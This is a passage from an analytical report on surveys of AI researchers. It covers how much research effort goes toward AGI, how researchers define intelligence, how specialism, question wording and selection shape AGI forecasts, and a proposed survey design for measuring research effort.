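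The same caution applies to symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most of the AAAI members surveyed thought a heavy dose of it would be necessary. Of those who answered the survey's reasoning questions, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, but the people who said this were about a third of all participants.

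### Four different questions

Accounts of the survey tend to conflate four questions: whether AGI is possible, whether current methods will reach it, whether the field should pursue it, and whether the respondent works on it. Only the last question measures how much research effort goes toward AGI.

A researcher's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. A designer of cognitive architectures may think AGI is possible and worth pursuing, work on it herself, and still be among the 76% because she expects current methods to fail. A radiologist who trains tumour detectors may expect the big laboratories to reach AGI by scaling current methods, wish they wouldn't try, and not work on AGI himself.

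The panel had 24 members, and the survey had 475 participants. Gizmodo conflated the two when it reported that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". Gizmodo also assumed that the field is pursuing AGI, which a survey question about methods can't establish.

**Is AGI possible?** O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked a similar question in a survey of 4,260 authors of AI papers, which was whether AGI is inevitable. They deliberately left the term undefined. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who disagreed don't necessarily think AGI is impossible, since some may think it is possible but that governments might prevent it.

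The UCL result is compatible with AAAI's 76%, since someone can be sure both that AGI is coming and that it will take new ideas. AAAI's panel took a similar position on robots. It wrote in its chapter on embodied AI that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles so far to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance, but that nobody can yet build one that does so across a broad range of tasks.

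**Will current methods reach it?** AAAI asked about "current AI approaches", which include much more than language models. Live Science changed this to scaling LLMs, and The Decoder made a similar change in its headline. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of those surveyed thought neural networks alone were not enough for AGI. That is a separate claim, since someone could agree with it and still believe that a very large neural network connected to a symbolic reasoning program would be enough.

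**Should the field pursue AGI?** AAAI made participants choose between pursuing AGI and aiming for an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, though the two aims are compatible. Safe Superintelligence would claim to be pursuing both. Participants may have chosen the risk-benefit option because AGI seemed dangerous, because it seemed impossible, or because "acceptable" is hard to vote against. Some may agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that AGI is a poor goal for the field. But the 77% who chose that option were not necessarily against AGI research. According to RTInsights, most participants either opposed halting it until people could fully control the resulting systems or thought a halt could not be enforced.

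Four in ten respondents to the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). Most thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. When asked how governments should change their funding, researchers clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less keen on military AI. These categories describe uses, and a hospital could use either narrow or general systems, so the answers don't show which kind researchers prefer.

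Discussions can bring out aims that survey designers didn't think to include. For *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) held roundtables with researchers at AAAI's 2025 conference and afterwards. But the ideas in the report are its authors' own, so it can't show how common they are among researchers.

### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

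Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, came closest to asking people what they work on. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they used social media and mailing lists to collect 303 complete responses from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped after the background questions, just before the part about what intelligence is.

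Those who went on chose from a list the criteria they considered relevant to intelligence. Of these respondents, 86% chose generalisation, which the survey defined as handling new types of data and situations, while 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. Only 23% chose having a physical body. Respondents agreed much less about LLMs. For each of the three most popular criteria, more than half thought the LLM systems of the time lacked it. Only 29% agreed that those systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. The survey also asked about a list of animals and machines, and the number of researchers who called LLM systems intelligent was between the numbers for ants and amoebas.

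Students were the most willing to call LLM systems intelligent (56%), followed by postdoctoral researchers (48%) and senior researchers (about 23%). The figure was about 27% among people who gave AI as their main field and 14% among computational linguists. Some groups were tiny, and the most favourable field, human–computer interaction, had eight respondents.

Højer and colleagues also asked about research goals, and let people choose more than one.

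| Research goal | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Adding to scientific knowledge | 72.5% |
| Creating practically useful technology | 58.1% |
| Discussing how technology and society interact | 21.8% |
| Creating intelligent technology | 16.2% |
| Other | 4.6% |

About 49 respondents (16.2%) said they wanted to create intelligent technology. This is the best recent survey figure under something like the aim criterion, but it doesn't measure AGI research. "Intelligent technology" could be a good chess program, and the sample includes neuroscientists and philosophers who don't build AI. The average respondent chose 1.7 goals, so most of the 49 were probably dividing their time. If they spent half their time on this goal, it would take up about 8% of all respondents' working time, assuming everyone worked the same hours. Højer and colleagues suspect that even 16.2% is too high, because people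 interested in intelligence were more likely to answer the survey.

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers how much of their working time goes to general or integrated systems, and that includes the UCL survey reported in the newest paper here. The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. The same team had already described this survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so the two publications aren't separate evidence.

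### The doubts about methods in 2026

All of these answers date from before April 2025, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. When Højer and colleagues asked which tests were adequate measures of intelligence, the most popular choice (37%) was tests of generalisation such as ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC-AGI-3, the version released in March 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI systems at the time scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input.

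It is therefore much harder to say that the best current systems lack generalisation, as 54% of Højer's respondents said of the systems of 2024. The respondents may still have been right about the systems they knew.

The scores are weaker evidence against AAAI's 76%. Doing well on one family of puzzles isn't AGI under the definitions used by RAND or Google DeepMind, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It's also unclear whether such progress counts as "scaling up current AI approaches". The gap between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, and companies have also trained models to reason at length before answering. People could disagree about whether that is a new approach or more scaling, and either side could cite AI100's 2026 panel, which credited scaling with past advances but expected further progress to need smarter algorithms.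 A new survey would therefore have to name the methods it covers.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

AAAI surveyed its own community. Its members, people who publish AI papers and staff at AI laboratories are different groups, though they overlap. The association was founded in 1979, when most AI was symbolic, so its members may have a higher opinion of symbolic methods than the average person training LLMs does.

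O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from people who had papers filed online under four AI categories. This included chemists who use machine learning and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who build it. Katja Grace and others drew the sample for the 2023 edition of their forecasting survey from six machine-learning and AI publication venues. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objects that the list left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her to ask for more work, and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

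Few surveys deliberately target laboratory staff. GovAI sent its 2023 *New Survey* to 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. That is a very high response rate, but GovAI handpicked the experts and asked them about safety practices.

The UCL survey had a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started it out of 99,516 invited. Only 4.3% of those invited gave usable responses (4,260 people). Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the respondents. Only 8% of those who named a country worked in China, far below China's share of AI papers in Hung's data. The survey was available only in English.

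A larger sample doesn't correct for this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 invited researchers work on AGI. If 10% of them reply but only 5% of the other 900 do, the survey gets 10 replies from AGI researchers and 45 from everybody else. AGI researchers then appear to be 18% of the field instead of 10%. Inviting 100,000 people at the same response rates would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 18%.

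The choice of population hardly matters for some opinions. Grace and others surveyed people from two conferences in 2022 and added four venues in 2023, and people from the new venues answered much as the others did. In the UCL survey, 47% of academics and 43% of researchers in industry thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work. But what people work on depends on who employs them. Suppose university researchers spend 10% of their time on general-purpose models and company researchers spend 60%. The overall share would be about 22% in a sample that is 77% academic. If the field is half academic and half corporate, the true share is 35%.

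### A questionnaire that would measure effort

A survey of effort would do better to avoid the words "AGI" and "intelligence" and ask about the last full working week, which people can remember in some detail. Four questions would be enough:

1. How many hours did you spend on AI research last week, leaving out teaching, administration and customer support? Please divide them between your projects.
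2. For each project, what is the system you are building or studying meant to do: one task or a few related tasks, or many different tasks with the same trained model? (Or does the project involve no particular system?)
3. Does the system have to combine several abilities, such as seeing, remembering, planning and acting, in a single task? If so, which ones?
4. What is your main reason for doing the project: to solve a practical problem, to understand something, to improve general-purpose models, to help build AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, or because an employer or funder chose it?

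The second question applies the object criterion, the third identifies integrated systems, and the fourth applies the aim criterion. Asking people whether their work will contribute to general AI would collect only predictions.

A researcher might work 40 hours, spending 20 on making LLMs cheaper to run, 12 on a tumour detector, and 8 on a robot that tidies kitchens, which she hopes is a step towards machines that can do whatever people can. General-purpose models would account for 50% of her time if it were classified by object. If it were classified by aim, the hours on the robot would count as 20% for general AI and the same 20% for an integrated system. If a survey asked only whether she worked on general AI, she would probably say yes and be counted as one whole researcher.

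To calculate a share for the field, the organisers would add up the hours for everyone in the sample. They would need separate random samples from universities, companies and government laboratories, weighted by the number of researchers in each. They should also pay people to answer, and telephone some of those who don't reply to find out whether their work is different. Companies might worry about secrets, but the form doesn't need project names, so staff could fill it in without revealing what they are building. If the largest laboratories still refused, the organisers could report a share for everyone else, but a share for the whole field would depend on a guess about those laboratories.

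## How a researcher's specialism affects their view of the field

Most AI researchers can say fairly reliably what they did at work last week, but journalists, funders and forecasters usually ask them harder questions, such as how close general AI is or where the field is heading. Few researchers have worked in more than a small part of the field, so their answers may depend on which part they know.

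### What specialists can and can't see

Researchers may judge progress across AI by progress in their own specialism. For example, a roboticist who has spent twenty years teaching mechanical hands to pick things up knows why a hand drops a wet glass and which solutions have already failed. But she has little time to read about language models, most of her colleagues are also roboticists, and she learns about the rest of AI largely from the news. She may therefore assume that the whole field is like grasping. If grasping is harder than most problems, she will be too pessimistic. Someone who trains LLMs to write code could be too optimistic, because a computer can check millions of practice programs automatically and most other work is much harder to check.

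One reason to trust specialists still is that outsiders mostly see demonstrations. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Katja Grace (2017) sorted 74 machine-learning researchers' written answers about what people who worry about AI misunderstand. Several of her categories seemed to her to express the same view, that the few impressive examples outsiders see are a large part of what a system can do, that the system often fails on slight variations, and that nobody knows how to make it general. Grace, who was worried about AI herself, concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. She also suspected that the researchers had wrongly assumed that anyone who worries about dangerous AI, as she did, must expect it soon.

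Specialists may also be less isolated than they used to be, because many researchers in vision, speech and translation now use transformers, and language researchers increasingly publish at general machine-learning conferences. If one of them finds that a transformer can't use input it processed an hour earlier, the others probably have the same problem. But researchers who share a method can also all miss a weakness that none of their tasks exposes.

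### Progress within subfields

Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried in *AI Progress Estimate* to ask specialists only about what they knew best. Between 2012 and 2017 he asked about 15 experts, mostly people he met at conferences and talks, what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well.

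Anyone who assumes a steady pace can turn such an answer into a forecast:

years left = years worked / share of the distance covered − years worked

The table applies this to some answers from the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

| Subfield | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
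| Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | Boi Faltings, Henry Kautz | Already past human level | 0 |
| Language | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

A person who asked only one of these experts about AI as a whole could have got almost any impression. Hanson thought 5–10% was typical, which suggested at least a century, and perhaps many centuries, to go. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for his whole list.

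AI Impacts had asked similar questions in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked there, and estimated how much of the distance to roughly human-level performance on its tasks the area had covered in that time. The same calculation on the 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure.

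Part of the difference comes from experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. The eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience had a median of 142 years, compared with 86 years for the 38 with at least ten years' experience and 24 years for the 69 with less than ten. Hanson's list also included subjects that nobody in the 2016 survey named, such as analogical reasoning.

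Experience could produce a gap like this even among researchers who agree about a subfield's history. Suppose a subfield had covered none of the distance in 1996, 2% by 2006 and 12% by 2016. Someone who started in 1996 has seen it cover 12% of the distance in twenty years, and at that pace the rest would take another 147 years. Someone who started in 2006 has seen it cover 10 percentage points in ten years, and at that pace the rest would take 88 years. These forecasts differ by about as much as the survey's medians for researchers with twenty and ten years' experience.

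Neither forecast is reliable if progress keeps speeding up, and 67% of the 2016 respondents thought it was speeding up in their area. A subfield that has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 years at a steady pace, but only about 21 if its rate of progress has been doubling every five years and continues to.

Cardie's estimate for language shows why estimating past progress and extrapolating from it need to be judged separately. She may well have been right in 2013 that the subfield had come 20% of the way in twenty years. At that pace, it would still have had 68 years to go in 2025, when GPT-5 got the maximum score for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence. Reading and writing are only part of language research, but the extrapolation did badly there, and Cardie couldn't have known from her expertise whether the pace would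 hold.

The 2016 answers also give a little evidence that narrow specialists are more pessimistic. The median was 32 years among people who named a broad area, such as machine learning or deep learning, and 44 among those who named a narrower one, such as robotics. AI Impacts had expected the opposite, because machine learning as a whole can't reach human level until its parts do. Perhaps people in a narrow area think more about its obstacles, and people in a broad one about its successes. The difference is small, though, and the published sizes of the two groups add up to 139, more than the 107 answers AI Impacts used.

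### Forecasts from different groups

If specialism affects researchers' views, people who work on AGI should have different expectations from other AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom compared four groups in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they asked each group when there would be a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

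| Group | Replies | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group expected such machines eight to ten years sooner than the others, a modest difference for a forecast several decades ahead. The groups disagreed more about what would happen next. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of their arrival, while the median among the most-cited authors was 50%. In the AGI group, 46% included copying a whole brain in a computer among the approaches that might contribute most, but none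 of the most-cited authors did.

People at the AGI conferences were also the most likely to reply, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised both events. They made up 42% of the respondents, and their median of 2040 matched the overall median, while the other three groups all had medians of 2048 or later. The overall median therefore depends heavily on the answers of people who had already decided that AI should return to general intelligence.

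The gap looks wider in a collection of public statements. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date for human-level AI in statements made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. It was 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The medians for the two groups of researchers come from only 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers, made over at least 12 years. People who spoke later had seen more, so part of the gap could come from when each group made its predictions.

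Forecasters who don't specialise in AI are another useful comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes 33 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting things like elections and wars. In 2022 they gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. They had little expertise in AI, and their forecasts about the growth of computing used in training have already proved wrong. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Their greater knowledge of AI may explain the earlier date, but ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts and many people revised their views after it.

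By 2026, specialists and superforecasters gave similar dates for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median was 2050 for the AI experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so these dates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

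The two groups could both be wrong, even though they agree. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, another publication from 2026, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Specialists ought to forecast benchmark results well, because benchmarks are close to what AI researchers work with every day. The experts could still be right about AGI, since doing well on a benchmark is much easier than doing every desk job.

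### How well language researchers knew their colleagues

These forecasts don't show whether researchers know what is happening in their field now. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested one part of that directly. It surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022 on 32 controversial statements. Respondents said whether they agreed with each one, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. "Colleagues" meant people with at least two recent papers at ACL's conferences. Of the 6,323 such people, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey.

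| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should take more from neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

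The guess about scaling was the least accurate in the survey. The guess about understanding was very accurate, but it is weak evidence of knowledge because opinion was evenly divided, and someone who knew nothing could have guessed 50%. Going by the published results, someone who picked the middle range for all 32 statements would have been off by about 16 percentage points on average. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points, and the most accurate group, who were only slightly confident, were off by 18.5. As individuals, active language researchers therefore guessed their colleagues' opinions slightly less accurately than someone who always picked the middle range.

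Most of the 83% who rejected the claim about scaling evidently guessed that far more of their colleagues accepted it than actually did. If specialists took themselves to be typical, this group should have guessed that few did. Social psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance, and it often happens when people with one view are much more vocal than everyone else. Michael and colleagues suspect that discussions on social media had this effect. Many of their respondents found the survey through Twitter, so the sample may have been especially exposed to those discussions.

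This tested knowledge of opinions, and a researcher might know what her colleagues work on without knowing what they believe. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers know what their colleagues work on. Conference organisers could easily do so by asking authors to guess what share of accepted papers had "foundation or frontier models" as their primary area, then comparing the guesses with the conference's records. They could also check whether people who work on LLMs guess higher than others.

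### Two dates for nearly the same event

The largest differences in expert forecasts seem to come from the wording of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. These are the two dates quoted at the start of the report.

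An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Businesses' slow adoption of new technology shouldn't explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Differences between the two groups of respondents are also unlikely to explain it, because they assigned the questions at random. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the gap isn't specific to one year.

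Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs machines would be able to do. Picturing a particular difficult job may make full automation seem further away. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption, which might have brought its date forward a little. The LessWrong essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* considers several explanations and finds none completely satisfactory. It mentions that pooling the two sets of answers gives 2073, but neither question asked about the event this date would describe.

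A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for particular years. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

The differences between specialists are fairly small compared with these effects. AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by 10 years in one comparison and 18 in the other. So when two experts publicly disagree by 50 years, it is worth checking whether they answered the same question before looking into their backgrounds. Asking more experts doesn't solve this problem, because the wording also affects the average of a thousand answers.

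Researchers may forecast better when questions are nearer-term and more specific. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, looked back at the 2016 forecasts and found them astonishingly good on tasks such as writing a high-school history essay. Only one outcome, for the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside the experts' 90% range. The article found the next survey much less impressive. Later groups gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, although they had seen six or seven more years of progress. If the 2016 group was right, the later groups did worse with more information, so some of the 2016 group's success may have been luck.

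### Training or selection?

Even where groups do differ, their work may not be the reason. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Suppose 200 students know the same amount about AI, and half of them expect AGI within twenty years. If 20% of that half and 5% of the other half go to work on AGI, the field gets 20 people who expect it by then and 5 who don't. So 80% of the AGI researchers expect it within twenty years, compared with 46% of the students who chose something else, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

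AI Impacts reasons that the effect of selection is probably no larger than the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of other AI researchers. Most of the bias should be in the smaller group, because removing a few optimists from a large field barely changes its average. But AI Impacts accepts that AGI researchers might know more about the subject or be prone to wishful thinking, and there is no way to tell from the data which explanation is right.

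Selection can also work in the other direction. A student who thinks that LLMs will never reason may go into symbolic AI, where her colleagues will mostly agree with her. An AGI researcher who loses faith in AGI after ten years may move to other work, and a survey of AGI researchers will then not include her.

Researchers' views also differ by employer. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 82% of academics thought private companies had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Company staff may have learned to see their employers' side, or people who dislike corporate research may have stayed at universities. Money could also affect which evidence researchers notice, even if they are honest. Someone who owns shares in an AI company benefits when investors believe AGI is near, while a professor who applies for grants to fix the weaknesses of LLMs benefits when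 funders believe those weaknesses are serious.

Company researchers can also see unreleased models that most outsiders can't. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, its staff and a few outside testers knew what the model could do, while almost everyone else judged the field by weaker systems. If an OpenAI researcher had been more optimistic than a professor that winter, the reason could have been her training, her original beliefs, her shares in the company or her access to GPT-4.

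Early access is the easiest of these explanations to test, because insiders lose that advantage when the model is released. If insiders were more optimistic only because they had seen the model, outsiders should become as optimistic once they have used it, at least until insiders see the next one. A gap that stayed the same would more likely come from incentives or selection.

### Following researchers when they move

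To separate the effects of training from those of selection, someone would have to survey the same people before and after they changed subfield. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a small repeat survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, though they weren't studying moves between subfields. In 2019 they contacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and received 84 replies, 49 of which they could match to usable earlier answers. The group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could easily have been chance.

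A longer study could follow doctoral students who hadn't yet chosen a subject and established researchers from many subfields. Each year they would answer the same questions and report their subfield, their employer and whether they had used any unreleased models. People who kept the same subfield and employer would serve as the comparison group, since everyone's views change when a new model comes out.

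Suppose that researchers who will later move into AGI research have a median forecast of 2045, and those who will stay elsewhere have a median of 2055. Two years after the move, the movers' median is 2038 and the stayers' is 2052. Ten years of the final 14-year gap existed before anyone changed jobs, so they reflect selection. The movers' median then came forward by seven years and the stayers' by three, so about four years of the gap come from whatever changed with the move.

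That last part could still come from training, incentives or access. The organisers could partly separate these by comparing people who changed subfield but kept their employer with people who did the reverse. To test the effect of access, a laboratory could choose outside researchers by lottery to try a model before its release. This experiment would be much more convincing than any comparison of volunteers.

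The calculation also assumes that, without the move, movers' views would have changed as much as everyone else's. A researcher may become excited about AGI and change jobs a year later because of it, and the organisers would then mistake a cause of the move for its effect. Several years of answers from before each move would help to reveal such cases.

The main difficulty is sample size. Zhang and colleagues got usable pairs of answers from 14% of the people they recontacted. If 10% of researchers changed subfield during the study, the organisers would need usable pairs from 2,000 people to include 200 who switched. At Zhang's rate, they would have to start with over 14,000 people, more than three times as many as answered the UCL survey. Payment would probably keep more of them in the study. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another, and got substantially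 more replies from the first. A cheaper start would be to add questions about subfield and employer to the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated surveys of its expert panel, which began in 2025.

### What to ask a specialist

A specialist is well placed to judge whether a new result in her subfield is real, which problems are still unsolved, and whether anyone has already tried an idea that looks new. A roboticist, for example, can tell whether the robot hand in a video can pick up glasses in general or only the one it has practised on. She can also give a reasonable account of her subfield's past progress, as long as she uses a fixed definition of it.

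A specialist can also help apply the contribution criterion, because she knows which ideas from outside her specialism have changed her own work, even though nobody can yet say which papers will lead to general AI. If roboticists, translators and chemists each listed the outside results they now depend on, the results that appeared on several lists would be good candidates for contributions to general capabilities. Such lists would miss recent work whose uses nobody has found yet.

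A researcher's opinion is much less reliable on when AGI will arrive, because that depends on investment, computing power and subfields she doesn't know. It is probably also a poor guide to how much of AI research aims at general or integrated capabilities. Language researchers misjudged what their own colleagues thought, and AI as a whole is much larger than language research. A better way to measure that share is to ask a representative sample of researchers how they each spent their week and estimate the total from their answers.
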